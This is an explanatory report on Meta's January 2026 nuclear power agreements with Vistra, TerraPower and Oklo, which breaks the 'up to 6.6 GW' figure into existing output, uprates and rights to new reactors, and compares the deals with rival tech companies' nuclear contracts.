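# Meta's January 2026 nuclear power deals with Vistra, TerraPower and Oklo

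## What did Meta announce in January 2026?

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, announced on 9 January 2026 that it had signed agreements with three American energy companies to support nuclear power on the grids that serve its data centers. Data centers are large buildings full of computers, which Meta uses to run its apps and train its artificial intelligence (AI) models. The newest sites draw as much electricity as a city. Prometheus, Meta's AI cluster in New Albany, Ohio, needs roughly 1 gigawatt (GW), about what one large reactor produces. Meta described the three deals together as "supporting up to 6.6 GW of new and existing clean energy by 2035".

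Of the three sellers, only Vistra has power plants in operation. The company, based in Irving, Texas, owns many kinds of power station, including three nuclear plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania that have run for decades. TerraPower, which Bill Gates helped to found, and Oklo, whose backers include OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, are developing new kinds of reactor. TerraPower's first plant has federal backing, and the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, used to sit on Oklo's board, as Camacho (2026) noted in *Meta to support 6.6 GW of nuclear across 3 companies* on the day of the announcement.

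Meta is buying 20 years of output from two nuclear plants Vistra already runs in Ohio, plus the extra output Vistra plans to get by upgrading those two plants and a third in Pennsylvania. Meta has agreed to help pay for the early development of two TerraPower reactors, and in return it also gets rights to energy from up to six more. It has agreed to pay Oklo in advance for power from reactors Oklo wants to build in southern Ohio, so that Oklo can buy fuel and start work on the site. All three deals grew out of a request for proposals Meta issued in December 2024.

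The headline number combines a purchase, a sort of development grant, a set of options and a prepayment. Most of the rest of this report tries to separate them, which requires a few terms from the electricity business.

### Power, energy and the market they trade in

Power is the rate at which a plant produces energy, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), where 1 GW is 1,000 MW. A plant that produces 1 MW for one hour makes one megawatt-hour (MWh) of energy, and a million of those make a terawatt-hour (TWh). Perry, the larger of Vistra's two Ohio plants, has a capacity of 1,268 MW, so it would make 11.1 TWh if it ran at full power for all 8,760 hours of a year.

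No plant does that. Reactors shut down every year and a half or two years for refueling, and now and then for repairs. The *capacity factor* is the correction for this:

capacity factor = energy produced in a year ÷ (capacity × 8,760 hours)

At a capacity factor of 90 percent, Perry would generate about 10 TWh a year. A solar farm with the same capacity, running at the 25 percent more typical of solar, would generate less than 3 TWh. A headline figure in gigawatts measures only the most that a set of plants can produce at one moment, so it is a poor way to compare how much different technologies produce over a year.

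*Firm power* is electricity that a buyer can count on at any hour, whatever the weather. A gas plant that sits idle for most of the year has a low capacity factor but still provides firm power, because its owner can start it on a windless night. Nuclear plants provide firm power and also run nearly all the time, which suits data centers, whose computers work around the clock. Meta gave this as its reason for wanting nuclear plants.

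A *power purchase agreement* (PPA) is a long-term contract to buy a plant's output on agreed terms. The seller gets predictable income, against which it can borrow or invest, and the buyer gets a predictable price. The plant doesn't need a direct power line to the buyer. Vistra (2026) stated that electricity from its plants would keep going to the grid for all users, and its chief executive, Jim Burke, repeated this to investors in February, according to World Nuclear News' *Amazon and Meta agreements boost Vistra nuclear plants*. Electricity on a shared grid can't be traced from a particular reactor to a particular server. Under the PPAs, Meta pays Vistra for the output of particular plants, while Meta's data centers draw electricity from the same grid as other users.

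For Ohio and Pennsylvania, that pool is PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, DC. PJM balances supply and demand from moment to moment and runs the wholesale markets where power plants sell energy, measured in megawatt-hours, and *capacity*. A plant's capacity is its maximum output, but the capacity sold in PJM's auctions is a plant owner's promise to be available when the grid is short. Vistra is selling Meta both energy and capacity. According to POWER Magazine's *Meta Locks In Up to 6.6 GW of Nuclear Power*, the two capacity auctions before the announcement both hit a price cap of more than $329 per megawatt-day. That comes to about $120,000 a year for each megawatt promised, on top of any income from selling energy.

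By then, high prices had led politicians from both parties to attack PJM's management of the grid. *Meta to Invest in Nuclear Plants in Ohio, Pennsylvania for AI* (Seddiq, 2026) reports that Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, had called PJM "too damn slow" the month before. Many of these politicians welcomed a large technology company's money for power plants. Shapiro, a Democrat, and Republican senators from Ohio and Pennsylvania gave approving quotes for Vistra's press release.

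An *uprate* is a licensed increase in the power that an existing reactor may produce. Vistra plans to upgrade equipment at its plants to achieve the uprates. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors in the United States, must approve them. Uprates add new capacity to the grid without requiring new reactors.

### Old reactors and untried designs

Buying power from a running reactor is very different from buying it from one that is still a design, though a press release can list both in the same units. Perry entered commercial operation in 1987 (Nuclear News, *The Meta-Vistra deal*, 2026), and the NRC renewed its license for another 20 years in July 2025. Its owner knows from experience how much power the plant produces and what it costs to run. The main uncertainties are how the plant will age and what the market will pay for its power.

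TerraPower's design, Natrium, has no such record. It is a 345 MW reactor cooled by liquid sodium, with molten salt to store heat. TerraPower received the construction permit for the first one, at Kemmerer in Wyoming, in March 2026, began building in April and expects to finish in 2030. In September, TerraPower and its main contractor, the engineering firm Bechtel, stopped working together, so TerraPower now has to find a new contractor for most of the work. World Nuclear News' *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project* (2026) reports that TerraPower did not expect the change to affect the schedule. The plants for Meta would come after the one at Kemmerer.

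Oklo is at a similar stage with its own sodium-cooled reactor, Aurora. It broke ground on the first unit in Idaho in September 2025, and in January 2026 it was aiming to start operation between late 2027 and early 2028. In its press release about the Meta deal, Oklo listed among the risks for investors that it is pursuing a market "with no commercial project operating".

Meta's statement that Aurora rests on "proven fast-reactor designs" is partly fair. Oklo draws on experience from EBR-II, an experimental sodium-cooled reactor that the US government ran at a national laboratory for decades. But EBR-II did not have to supply electricity by a customer's planned date at a price the customer would pay. Nobody has yet done that with an Aurora or a Natrium, and the cost, construction time and capacity factor of both are still engineering estimates.

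### What makes up the 6.6 gigawatts

Meta announced the sizes of the individual parts of the deals but did not add them up. The table gives the total, using figures that the four companies published.

| Part | Amount (MW) | Share of total | Status in December 2026 | Meta's commitment | Target date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present output of Perry and Davis-Besse, Ohio | 2,176 | 33.1% | Running | 20-year purchase | Deliveries start late 2026, full by end of 2027 |
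| Uprates at Perry, Davis-Besse and Beaver Valley | 433 | 6.6% | Planned | 20-year purchase, with conditions and termination rights | 2031 to 2034 |
| Oklo's Aurora campus, Pike County, Ohio | up to 1,200 | 18.3% | Planned; fuel contracts in place for the first phase | Prepayment for power, and project funding | First phase as early as 2030, full size by 2034 |
| TerraPower's first two Natrium units for Meta | up to 690 | 10.5% | Early development | Development funding | As early as 2032 |
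| Up to six more Natrium units | about 2,070 | 31.5% | Proposed | Rights to energy | By 2035 |
| **Total** | **about 6,569** | **100%** | | | |

A third of the total capacity was already on the grid before Meta signed the deals. The 2,176 MW is the whole capacity of Perry (1,268 MW) and Davis-Besse (908 MW), so Meta has contracted for everything the two plants now produce. With the uprates included, about 40 percent of the total depends on existing reactors. Vistra advertised that more than 15 percent of its contracted capacity would be new to PJM, which is correct (433 of 2,609 MW is nearly 17 percent). Across all three deals, the uprates are only 7 percent of the capacity, though together they are still larger than one Natrium unit.

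The remaining 60 percent, 3,960 MW, depends on the two untried designs. Just over half of that is the six later Natrium units, to which Meta has rights but for which neither company has disclosed a firm order. Without those six units, the headline total would be 4.5 GW.

Meta and the politicians alongside it stressed the new power, which totals 4,393 MW across the three deals. About a tenth of it comes from uprates. The other nine-tenths has to come from reactors of a kind that nobody has yet run commercially, all within nine years of the announcement.

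Oklo rates its Idaho unit at 75 MW. Nuclear News' *Meta’s new nuclear deals with Oklo and TerraPower* (2026) calculated that the 1,200 MW Ohio campus would need as many as 16 reactors if Oklo builds the same model there. The same article described TerraPower's terms as less developed than Oklo's. In January, TerraPower and Meta had not chosen a site for even the first pair of reactors, and TerraPower (2026) said only that the companies would aim to identify one "in the coming months".

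Meta said all the projects would deliver power to the grids that support its operations, including Prometheus. Vistra's plants and Oklo's campus are in PJM territory and together account for 3,809 MW, or 58 percent of the 6.6 GW. The TerraPower agreement is for plants "in the United States", so whether any of them will supply the grid that serves Ohio depends on where TerraPower builds.

Burke told investors in February 2026 that he expected deliveries from Perry to begin in December 2026 and from Davis-Besse in December 2027. If every company keeps to its most optimistic schedule, no other power will arrive until 2030, when the first Auroras could start. The uprates would follow in 2031 and the first Natrium units in 2032. Meta expected to switch on Prometheus in 2026. For the rest of this decade, the great majority of the nuclear power Meta is paying for will come from two plants that were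 already running.

### What the total leaves out

Three further quantities appear in or near the announcement, and none of them belongs in the 6.6 GW.

Natrium's storage capacity is the figure most likely to confuse readers. Each unit can raise its output from 345 to 500 MW for more than five hours by drawing on heat stored in molten salt. Across eight units, this adds the 1.2 GW of "built-in storage" that Meta mentioned and brings TerraPower's total for its part of the deals to 4 GW. Meta was right to leave the storage out of its own 6.6 GW total, because the stored heat comes from the reactors and the salt only lets the operator shift energy from quiet hours to busy ones. Adding the two figures gives 7.8 GW, which the plants could reach for an evening but not sustain.

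The second is Clinton, a 1,121 MW plant in Illinois whose output Meta agreed to buy from Constellation in June 2025. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, named Constellation alongside the three new partners when he called Meta one of the largest corporate buyers of nuclear energy in American history. The 6.6 GW figure covers only the three new partners, and adding Clinton would bring the total to about 7.7 GW.

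At the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, Meta is buying only the planned 140 MW of uprates, and none of the two reactors' existing 1,872 MW. Vistra was still looking for customers for that existing power in February. Meta wrote of agreements that would "extend and expand" three plants, which could easily be misread to mean that it had bought the output of all three.

### How much energy is that?

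At full output all year, 6.6 GW would make about 58 TWh. Assume instead a capacity factor of 90 percent, a round figure in keeping with how American reactors usually run, and the answer is about 52 TWh:

6.6 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.90 ≈ 52,000 GWh = 52 TWh

Perry and Davis-Besse account for roughly 17 TWh of this, the uprates for 3 and the new designs for 31. The 90 percent figure is a reasonable guess for the old plants but optimistic for Aurora and Natrium, because the first units of any complicated machine tend to stop more often than their designers planned. If the new reactors averaged 75 percent, the yearly total would fall to about 47 TWh.

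Camacho compared 6.6 GW to the power consumption of 5.4 million homes. That works out to an average of 1.2 kilowatts per home, or about 10,700 kilowatt-hours a year, which is plausible for an American household. But the comparison assumes that every reactor is built and that all the plants run at full power without interruption. If they averaged 90 percent of full power, they would match the consumption of about 4.9 million homes.

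### "Up to", "support" and "as early as"

The companies' figure of "up to 6.6 GW" is a maximum, and neither Meta nor its suppliers promised the full amount. Camacho left out "up to" in an article published the same morning and wrote that Meta was financially supporting 6.6 GW.

"Support" is even vaguer, because no more exact verb fits all three deals. Meta wrote that it "will purchase" energy from Vistra's running plants, that its funding for TerraPower "supports the development" of two units, and that Oklo's campus "may come online as early as 2030". Supporting a reactor can mean buying its output for 20 years, or paying for some of the engineering and waiting to see whether the reactor gets built. A right to energy is weaker still, since the holder can decline to use it, and TerraPower has to build the plant before there is any energy to claim.

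A start "as early as" 2032 is the best case, with no latest date given. Meta and Oklo used the word "targeted" for the later phases, which is not a commitment either. In August 2026, TerraPower still described the agreement as covering "up to eight" plants by 2035, the same wording as in January.

Even the Vistra contracts, the firmest of the three deals, are partly conditional. In its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice to investors filed with the US securities regulator on the day of the announcement, Vistra warned that its ability to complete the uprates on the agreed terms and schedule was subject to "various conditions, milestones, and termination rights in certain circumstances". It attached no such warning to the output of the running reactors. Going by the companies' wording, Meta has clearly agreed to buy 2,176 MW of the 6.6 GW from existing capacity.

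None of the companies disclosed a price. Meta did not say how much it will pay per megawatt-hour, how much it will prepay Oklo or how much funding it will provide to TerraPower. Vistra told investors how much it expected the contracts to add to its cash flow, but analysts can only infer a price from that. Oklo came closest to giving a figure in its brochure for residents of Pike County, *Aurora powerhouse project in Pike County, Ohio* (2026), which refers to a "multi-billion-dollar clean energy agreement". The phrase seems to describe the whole arrangement, including years of future power sales, rather than the amount Meta is paying up front.

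The prepayment appears to be real and binding. Oklo called it "binding" in a 9 January social media post, which IBTimes UK's *Oklo Stock Jumps 20% as Meta's £120 Billion Nuclear Gamble Powers AI* reproduced. On 12 November, Oklo (2026) announced fuel contracts that it said Meta's prepayment was supporting, but it did not say how large the prepayment was.

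## How did Meta's search for nuclear power lead to these deals?

Meta's willingness to pay Oklo and TerraPower years before either can deliver electricity dates back to December 2024, when it invited nuclear developers to bid for its business. Meta had been buying wind and solar power for more than a decade but had no nuclear contracts. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta launches nuclear power RFP* (2024), its earlier plan for a nuclear-powered AI data center had reportedly just been obstructed by the discovery of a rare bee species on the site.

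### The request for new reactors

On 3 December 2024, Meta announced a *request for proposals*, a formal invitation to submit bids, for 1 to 4 GW of new nuclear capacity in the United States, with deliveries starting in the early 2030s. Meta said in *Accelerating the Next Wave of Nuclear to Power AI Innovation* (2024) that it wanted partners who would "ultimately permit, design, engineer, finance, construct, and operate" the plants. Urvi Parekh, Meta's head of global energy, said in an interview for Axios' *Meta joins the nuclear-powered AI fray* (2024) that Meta was looking for companies that would stay with a project from finding the land to running the finished plant.

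Meta left most other details open. A spokesperson said it would consider large or small reactors and had no particular number of partners in mind, ESG Dive reported. Parekh called the company "geographically agnostic" because the places where developers could build fastest might not be near any of its data centers. The spokesperson expected the reactors to support Meta's data centers in general, not specific locations. The 2024 announcement does not mention Prometheus, which featured prominently in January 2026.

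Meta wanted several units because building more of them could lower the cost. The first reactor of a new design is expensive partly because its builder has to finish the engineering, find suppliers and train workers. Later reactors can reuse much of that work, but a developer with one small order has little reason to set up a supply chain for ten reactors. Meta argued that building at scale offered "the best chance of rapidly reducing cost", and that working with the same partner on several projects and locations would let it choose sites strategically. The theory is reasonable, but the savings for Natrium and Aurora are still forecasts.

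Meta also said it had to get involved earlier than it would with a wind or solar farm, because nuclear projects need more capital, take longer to develop, face more regulation and run for longer once built. A reactor developer must spend years on site studies, engineering and license applications before construction can start, and a promise to buy electricity in 2032 doesn't fund that work in 2026. Parekh told Axios that Meta was therefore open to sharing costs early in development as well as buying the power later. She hoped this would help overcome the industry's "hesitancy" to commit money. Meta's prepayment to Oklo and its funding for TerraPower are both examples of this early support.

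Meta planned to build data centers without waiting for reactors. That same week, S&P Global (2024) reported that the utility Entergy Louisiana had applied to build two 754 MW gas plants after agreeing to supply a new Meta data center in the state.

### The bids and the shortlist

Companies had until 3 January 2025 to apply to take part and until 7 February to submit initial proposals. According to Meta's *Nuclear Energy RFP Qualification Intake*, Meta sent the full request only to organizations that it judged qualified and that had signed a nondisclosure agreement. Outsiders therefore know the request mainly from Meta's public summaries.

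In June 2025 Meta announced that it had received more than 50 qualified submissions from utilities, developers and reactor manufacturers, covering sites in more than 20 states. Meta said it was giving priority to sites where development could move quickly, with "high degrees of certainty on execution and timeline". It had shortlisted projects in several states and was in final discussions about them. It did not name the shortlisted bidders or explain how it had weighed speed against price or the maturity of a design. Meta hoped to finish the process that year, but did not announce the deals until 9 January 2026.

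### The Clinton agreement

In the same June announcement, Meta revealed its first nuclear contract, for a plant that had been running since 1987. Constellation, the largest owner of nuclear plants in the United States, agreed to sell Meta the output of its 1,121 MW Clinton plant in Illinois for 20 years from June 2027. The deal also supports a 30 MW increase in the plant's capacity and the renewal of its license.

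Clinton was due to shut in 2017 after years of financial losses, until Illinois created a subsidy called the *zero emission credit* (Constellation, 2025). Electricity customers in the state fund these credits, which pay the plant for generating electricity without carbon emissions. The program ends in May 2027, according to Constellation's *Central Illinois Rallies to Celebrate a New Era* (2025), and Meta's contract starts the following month. Constellation described the contract as a market-based arrangement that "essentially replaces" the subsidy. Neither company disclosed the contract's price.

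*Constellation and Meta PPA*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, classes the agreement as a *virtual* PPA. Under this type of contract, the plant sells its electricity into the wholesale market as usual. If the market price is below the price agreed with the buyer, the buyer pays the plant the difference, and if it is above, the plant pays the buyer the difference. The plant gets a steady income either way. Clinton is on the grid run by MISO, PJM's neighbor to the west, so its electricity goes to a different market from the one that serves Prometheus.

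Meta treated Clinton as separate from its request for proposals, partly because the request was for new reactors and Clinton is an old one. Constellation also needed a buyer much sooner, because the subsidy was due to end in 2027, several years before any new reactor could be ready.

The two efforts were connected. Meta said that, while learning about the industry, it had heard that existing plants could not keep running indefinitely without partners to help extend their licenses and increase their output. It concluded that keeping such a plant open would have "the same positive effect as adding new clean energy to the grid". This was a change for Meta, which had made adding new projects a basic principle of its renewable energy purchases. The argument holds only if the plant would otherwise have closed, and Constellation had an interest in saying that it would have.

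Clinton may also get a new reactor. Constellation said it was considering either extending the site's *early site permit*, which is the NRC's approval of a location before a decision to build, or applying for a construction permit. It has not committed to either.

### What Meta asked for and what it signed

By January 2026, Meta had agreements for roughly as much new nuclear power as it had asked for, plus a large amount of power from existing plants that its request had not covered.

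| | Request, December 2024 | Deals, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New reactors | 1 to 4 GW | Up to 3.96 GW, including 2.07 GW to which Meta has only rights |
| First deliveries | Early 2030s | 2030 (Oklo) and 2032 (TerraPower) at the earliest |
| Reactor type | Large or small | Sodium-cooled designs of 75 and 345 MW |
| Number of units | Several, across locations | Up to 8 from TerraPower and perhaps 16 from Oklo |
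| Running plants | Not sought | 2,176 MW, plus 433 MW of uprates |

The 3.96 GW is close to the top of Meta's range. Without the six later Natrium units, the total would be 1.89 GW, still well above the minimum.

It is less clear that Meta got the certainty it had wanted. The spokesperson had said in 2024 that partners should have experience of building complex infrastructure, but neither Oklo nor TerraPower had ever completed a power plant. Latitude Media judged their timelines "aggressive, perhaps implausibly so", since neither had an NRC construction permit at the time. Parekh's comment to the Wall Street Journal, that "the schedule is challenging, but we think it's important to be bold", was also well short of the standard Meta had set in June.

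TerraPower and Oklo were further along than most developers of new reactor designs. By the time of the deals, the NRC had completed its final safety evaluation of TerraPower's Wyoming plant, and POWER Magazine considered it the most advanced commercial project in the country among reactors not cooled by ordinary water. Oklo had broken ground in Idaho and bought more than 200 acres in Pike County. Meta could have chosen a large conventional reactor, a technology with decades of operating experience, but it has not said whether anyone offered one on acceptable terms. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies, cited by Latitude Media, took the deals as evidence that the big technology companies prefer newer designs and will pay for them.

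Meta presented all three January agreements as the result of its request for proposals. The application page had asked for developers with "new nuclear energy resources", either small or large, but Vistra's reactors have all run for decades. Meta has not explained why it included running plants. The most likely explanation is the argument it had already used for Clinton, since it introduced the Vistra contracts in January as "additional" agreements of the same kind. Clinton and the two Ohio plants together have about 3.3 GW of existing capacity, so most of what Meta has obtained so far comes from reactors that were already running.

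### How Microsoft, Google and Amazon compare

Meta came to nuclear power slightly later than its main rivals. In the autumn of 2024, before Meta's request, Microsoft agreed to buy power from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island that Constellation plans to reopen. Around the same time, Google backed Kairos Power and Amazon backed X-energy, both developers of small reactors.

Amazon ran into one of the difficulties in Pennsylvania, where it had bought a data center campus next to Talen Energy's Susquehanna nuclear plant, intending to draw power directly from it. In late 2024, federal regulators rejected an agreement that would have let Amazon expand the arrangement, Data Center Dynamics reported. Amazon and Talen announced a new contract for up to 1,920 MW in June 2025. Meta's purchases from Vistra don't depend on a direct connection to a plant.

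The other companies have also turned more to existing plants. World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026) describes two agreements that Constellation and Google announced on 6 October. Google will support 890 MW of uprates at 11 reactors through a 20-year contract, and will separately buy 2,700 MW from Constellation's fleet in PJM for 15 years. Days earlier, Amazon had signed a 20-year contract supporting 190 MW of extra capacity at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM* (Walton, 2026) notes that the two uprate deals added up to almost 1.1 GW in about a week.

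Microsoft's reactor at Three Mile Island was still closed in mid-October, when *US Nuclear Operators Pursue Reactor Uprates as AI Electricity Demand Surges* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, listed the plant among those "racing to reopen". The table shows the main contracts. The Susquehanna terms come from Gravel2Gavel's *Data Center Project Tracker* (2026), which a law firm compiled in May.

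| Buyer | Plant or developer | Agreement | Stage and schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Crane, formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1 | 835 MW for 20 years | Closed; original restart target 2027 or 2028 |
| Google | 11 Constellation reactors | 890 MW of uprates for 20 years | First uprate due by 2028 |
| Google | Constellation's PJM fleet | 2,700 MW for 15 years | Existing plants |
| Google | Duane Arnold, Iowa | Restart of more than 600 MW | Closed; NextEra Energy plans to reopen it |
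| Google | Kairos Power | 500 MW by 2035 | In development; first unit due in 2030 |
| Amazon | Susquehanna, Pennsylvania | 1,920 MW through 2042 | Running; full volume by 2032 |
| Amazon | Comanche Peak, Texas | 1,200 MW for 20 years | Running; deliveries from late 2027, full volume by 2032 |
| Amazon | Calvert Cliffs, Maryland | 190 MW of extra capacity for 20 years | Running plant; expansion planned |
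| Amazon | X-energy | $500 million investment; up to 5 GW by 2039 | In development; first four units planned in Washington state |

Meta said in January that Vistra's 433 MW would be the largest set of uprates any corporate customer had supported in the United States. Google surpassed it nine months later with 890 MW, about twice as much. Peterson Corio (2026), in *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants*, expects all of Google's 890 MW before the end of 2032, whereas Vistra plans to finish its uprates for Meta in 2034.

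Meta stands out more for its ambitions in new reactors. Its potential 3.96 GW by 2035 is about eight times what Google has agreed with Kairos for the same year. Amazon and X-energy have a larger goal, but their target date is 2039. All these totals depend on developers that have not yet put a commercial plant into service, so a larger total doesn't necessarily mean a stronger commitment.

### Meta's nuclear deals since January 2026

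Meta has added one agreement with a nuclear component since January and shows no sign of having dropped any earlier ones. Oklo's November fuel contracts suggest that the Ohio project is still going ahead. *Centrus, Oklo deal secures fuel for Ohio reactor deployment* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the contracts cover up to five reactors.

The new agreement concerns Hyperion, Meta's data center campus in northeast Louisiana, which could grow to 5 GW. In late March, Entergy announced a plan to supply the site that includes uprates of existing nuclear plants and a memorandum of understanding to explore new nuclear power, which commits the parties only to talks. Entergy gave no figure for the uprates. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) reported that Entergy's Louisiana subsidiary operates two nuclear plants, River Bend and Waterford 3, and that Meta is to pay for the investments.

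River Bend looks like the likelier place to start. In the spring, Entergy's chief financial officer, Kimberly Fontan, told analysts that the company would add an upgrade there to its spending plan once the project was firmer, according to T&D World's *Entergy boosts four-year capex plan by $14B*. In June, federal officials consulted Louisiana's historic preservation office about replacing the plant's low-pressure turbines, as part of a review for a possible loan guarantee. Their letter, the Department of Energy's *Section 106 Consultation, Entergy River Bend Low Pressure Turbines Replacement Project* (2026), may concern the same upgrade, although owners also replace old turbines as ordinary maintenance.

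Gas makes up far more of the Louisiana plan than nuclear power does. Entergy wants to build seven new gas plants for the project, with more than 5,200 MW of combined capacity. S&P Global put their cost at $12.9 billion and said the plan needed approval from state regulators.

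## What is Meta buying from Vistra's existing plants?

Meta has agreed to buy the entire current output of two plants, Perry and Davis-Besse, for 20 years. Both are on the Ohio shore of Lake Erie. Perry (1,268 MW) is about 40 miles northeast of Cleveland, and Davis-Besse (908 MW) is about 35 miles east of Toledo. Each has a single reactor and more than 600 full-time jobs, according to Vistra. Having one reactor is a financial handicap because a plant needs guards, operators and engineers whether it has one reactor or two, and a single-reactor plant has less output to pay for them.

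Beaver Valley, Vistra's two-reactor plant near Pittsburgh, is in the deal only for its planned uprates, and Vistra hopes to sell the plant's existing output to someone else. In Vistra's *VST Q4 2025 Earnings Call* on 26 February 2026, chief strategy officer Stacey Doré told analysts that interest in Beaver Valley was very high. A buyer could build a data center next to the plant or take the power through the grid. Ryder (2026), in *Vistra Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*, reported that in November Vistra was still talking to customers about its existing nuclear and gas plants.

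### Energy, capacity and the right to call it clean

In its January filing, Vistra listed "energy and capacity" from each plant. Large electricity users in PJM pay for both, usually through their suppliers, so a company that contracted only for energy would still be exposed to PJM's auction prices for capacity. The deal gives Meta some protection against both costs.

Vistra had very probably already sold Perry's capacity for the first 18 months of the contract before the companies announced it. PJM auctions capacity for years that run from June to May, and owners of existing plants generally have to offer theirs. By the time of the announcement, PJM had held its auctions for every year up to May 2028. Vistra could still pass the auction income on to Meta or deduct it from Meta's bill, but neither company has explained the arrangement.

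Contracts of this kind often also include *environmental attributes*. These are certificates that each entitle their owner to claim a megawatt-hour of clean generation, so that two companies can't both claim the same one. Vistra described the power as carbon-free but did not say who would get the certificates. When Meta agreed to buy power from a 144 MW solar project in Texas, the developer, Apex Clean Energy, said Meta would receive exclusive rights to all the attributes, according to DiGangi (2026), in *Meta, Apex Clean Energy agree to 144-MW Texas solar PPA*. Meta probably gets the certificates from Vistra too, since it would have little reason to pay for carbon-free power and leave them with the seller.

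### Why the electricity stays on the grid

Doré described the Meta contracts to analysts as "more akin to a typical front-of-the-meter deal", in which the customer takes its power from the public grid. She added that the deal did not depend on any particular *load*, or user of electricity. Meta named Prometheus in its announcement, but by Doré's account the contracts would work the same if Meta used the power elsewhere in PJM.

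Under Vistra's contract with Amazon at Comanche Peak in Texas, Amazon will build a facility on the plant's land to use 1,200 MW, and plans to bring an equal amount of backup generation. Meta, by contrast, doesn't have to build anything at Perry or Davis-Besse, or wait for a new grid connection there. In February, PJM and federal regulators were still working out the disputed terms for data centers that share a site with a power plant, but Doré did not expect the changes to affect the Meta deal.

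Using the grid also lets Meta's computers keep running when Perry shuts down to refuel, because other power stations make up the difference. But the contracts don't deliver electricity to its data centers, so Meta still has to arrange and pay for what they take from the grid.

### What a fixed price does for a nuclear plant

Most of a nuclear plant's costs stay the same however much power it generates. Fuel is cheap compared with staff, security and maintenance, so owners run their reactors as much as they can and accept the market price. In PJM, the last plant needed to meet demand sets the price for every plant, and it often burns natural gas. A drop in gas prices can therefore eliminate a nuclear plant's profit.

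A long-term contract replaces the market price with an agreed one. Vistra has not disclosed whether Meta's price is flat, rises with inflation or follows some other formula. The example here assumes the simplest case, a flat $80 for each megawatt-hour that covers energy, capacity and certificates together. The $80 is hypothetical. At a capacity factor of 90 percent, Perry would generate 10.0 TWh a year and Davis-Besse 7.2 TWh:

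2,176 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.90 ≈ 17.16 million MWh

17.16 million MWh × $80 ≈ $1.37 billion a year

That would come to about $27 billion over 20 years. The table compares this total with what the plants would earn by selling the same output at three possible market prices, before any tax credits.

| Market price for energy and capacity, per MWh | Plants' yearly income without the contract | Yearly income with the contract | Meta pays, compared with the market |
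|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $0.69 billion | $1.37 billion | $0.69 billion more |
| $60 | $1.03 billion | $1.37 billion | $0.34 billion more |
| $100 | $1.72 billion | $1.37 billion | $0.34 billion less |

Vistra gives up the chance of a very good year to avoid very bad ones. Meta takes the opposite position, which suits a company that expects to buy a lot of electricity. If PJM prices soar, Meta's data centers will cost more to run, but the contracts will look cheap compared with the market.

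Even without Meta, Vistra would have some protection from market prices because it sells much of its output in advance. By November it had hedged 78 percent of its overall position for 2028, Ryder reported. But such hedges usually extend only a few years ahead, while equipment for a nuclear plant can take decades to pay for itself. Vistra's chief executive, Jim Burke, told investors in February that longer contracts would also leave the company less exposed to changes in tax policy. He expected nearly half of its earnings to come from "highly stable" sources, counting its retail business and the contracts it had already signed.

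### What the filings suggest about the price

Vistra's cash flow forecasts allow a rough estimate of how far Meta's price is above the market. Once both plants are delivering in full, Vistra expects the sale of their existing output to raise its yearly "adjusted free cash flow before growth" by 8 to 10 percent. This is the company's own measure of the cash it produces before spending on expansion. The percentages refer to its 2026 forecast, which Vistra (2026) put at $3.925 billion to $4.725 billion when it reported its 2025 results. Using the midpoint, the gain is about $350 million to $430 million a year.

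That figure is cash flow. Vistra expects about 80 percent of the added earnings before interest, tax and depreciation from the Meta contracts to become cash flow, so the added earnings should be about $430 million to $540 million. Spread over 17.16 million MWh, that is a premium of roughly $25 to $32 per megawatt-hour over what Vistra had otherwise expected to earn. The 80 percent is an average that also covers the uprates, so the premium on existing output could be somewhat different.

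To estimate Meta's price, one has to guess the market income Vistra assumed and add the premium. If Vistra assumed $60 per megawatt-hour, as in the middle row of the table, Meta is paying about $85 to $92. If it assumed $50, Meta is paying $75 to $82. These are inferences from Vistra's forecasts, and neither company has confirmed a price.

Coverage of the deals includes much higher figures, but they seem to concern new reactors. Energy Connects' *Meta Signs Multi-Gigawatt Nuclear Deals for AI Data Centers* estimates that nuclear power could cost Meta $141 to $220 per megawatt-hour, compared with about $50 to $60 for gas, wind or solar. The estimate directly follows a discussion of reactor construction costs. Perry and Davis-Besse are already built, and a price in that range would be hard to reconcile with the modest gain Vistra has forecast.

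The premium may have shrunk since January. Burke told investors in November that forward prices in PJM, today's prices for electricity delivered in later years, had risen. If Meta's price is fixed, Vistra is now giving up more market income by selling to Meta.

### Have deliveries begun?

Meta is due to start buying power from Perry in December 2026 and from Davis-Besse a year later. Until then it would buy only from Perry, which accounts for 58 percent of the existing capacity under contract. The first full year with both plants would be 2028.

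Vistra's chief financial officer, Kris Moldovan, told analysts in February that Perry's first full year under contract would add to earnings in 2027. Moldovan put the combined gain from the Meta contracts and Vistra's purchase of the gas plant owner Cogentrix at $700 million to $750 million for that year. In November Vistra included the Perry contract in its official 2027 forecast, which suggests that it still expected the contract to start on time.

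As of 5 December 2026, neither company appears to have announced that deliveries have begun. The start may attract little notice, because Perry will keep sending the same electricity to the same grid and only the payments will change.

### How the plants nearly closed

Meta's money follows at least one earlier attempt to give these plants a more reliable income. In March 2018, their owner, FirstEnergy Solutions, a subsidiary of the Ohio company FirstEnergy, announced that it would close Perry, Davis-Besse and Beaver Valley by the end of 2021. It filed for bankruptcy a few days later. Cheap gas from the shale fields of Pennsylvania and Ohio had pushed down electricity prices, and demand was barely growing.

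Ohio's legislature responded with House Bill 6, which became law in July 2019. It created a statewide charge on electricity bills, from which Perry and Davis-Besse were to receive about $150 million a year from 2021 to 2027, or $9 per megawatt-hour. The law also subsidized two coal plants and reduced Ohio's requirements for renewable energy and energy efficiency. FirstEnergy Solutions then withdrew its plan to close Perry and Davis-Besse.

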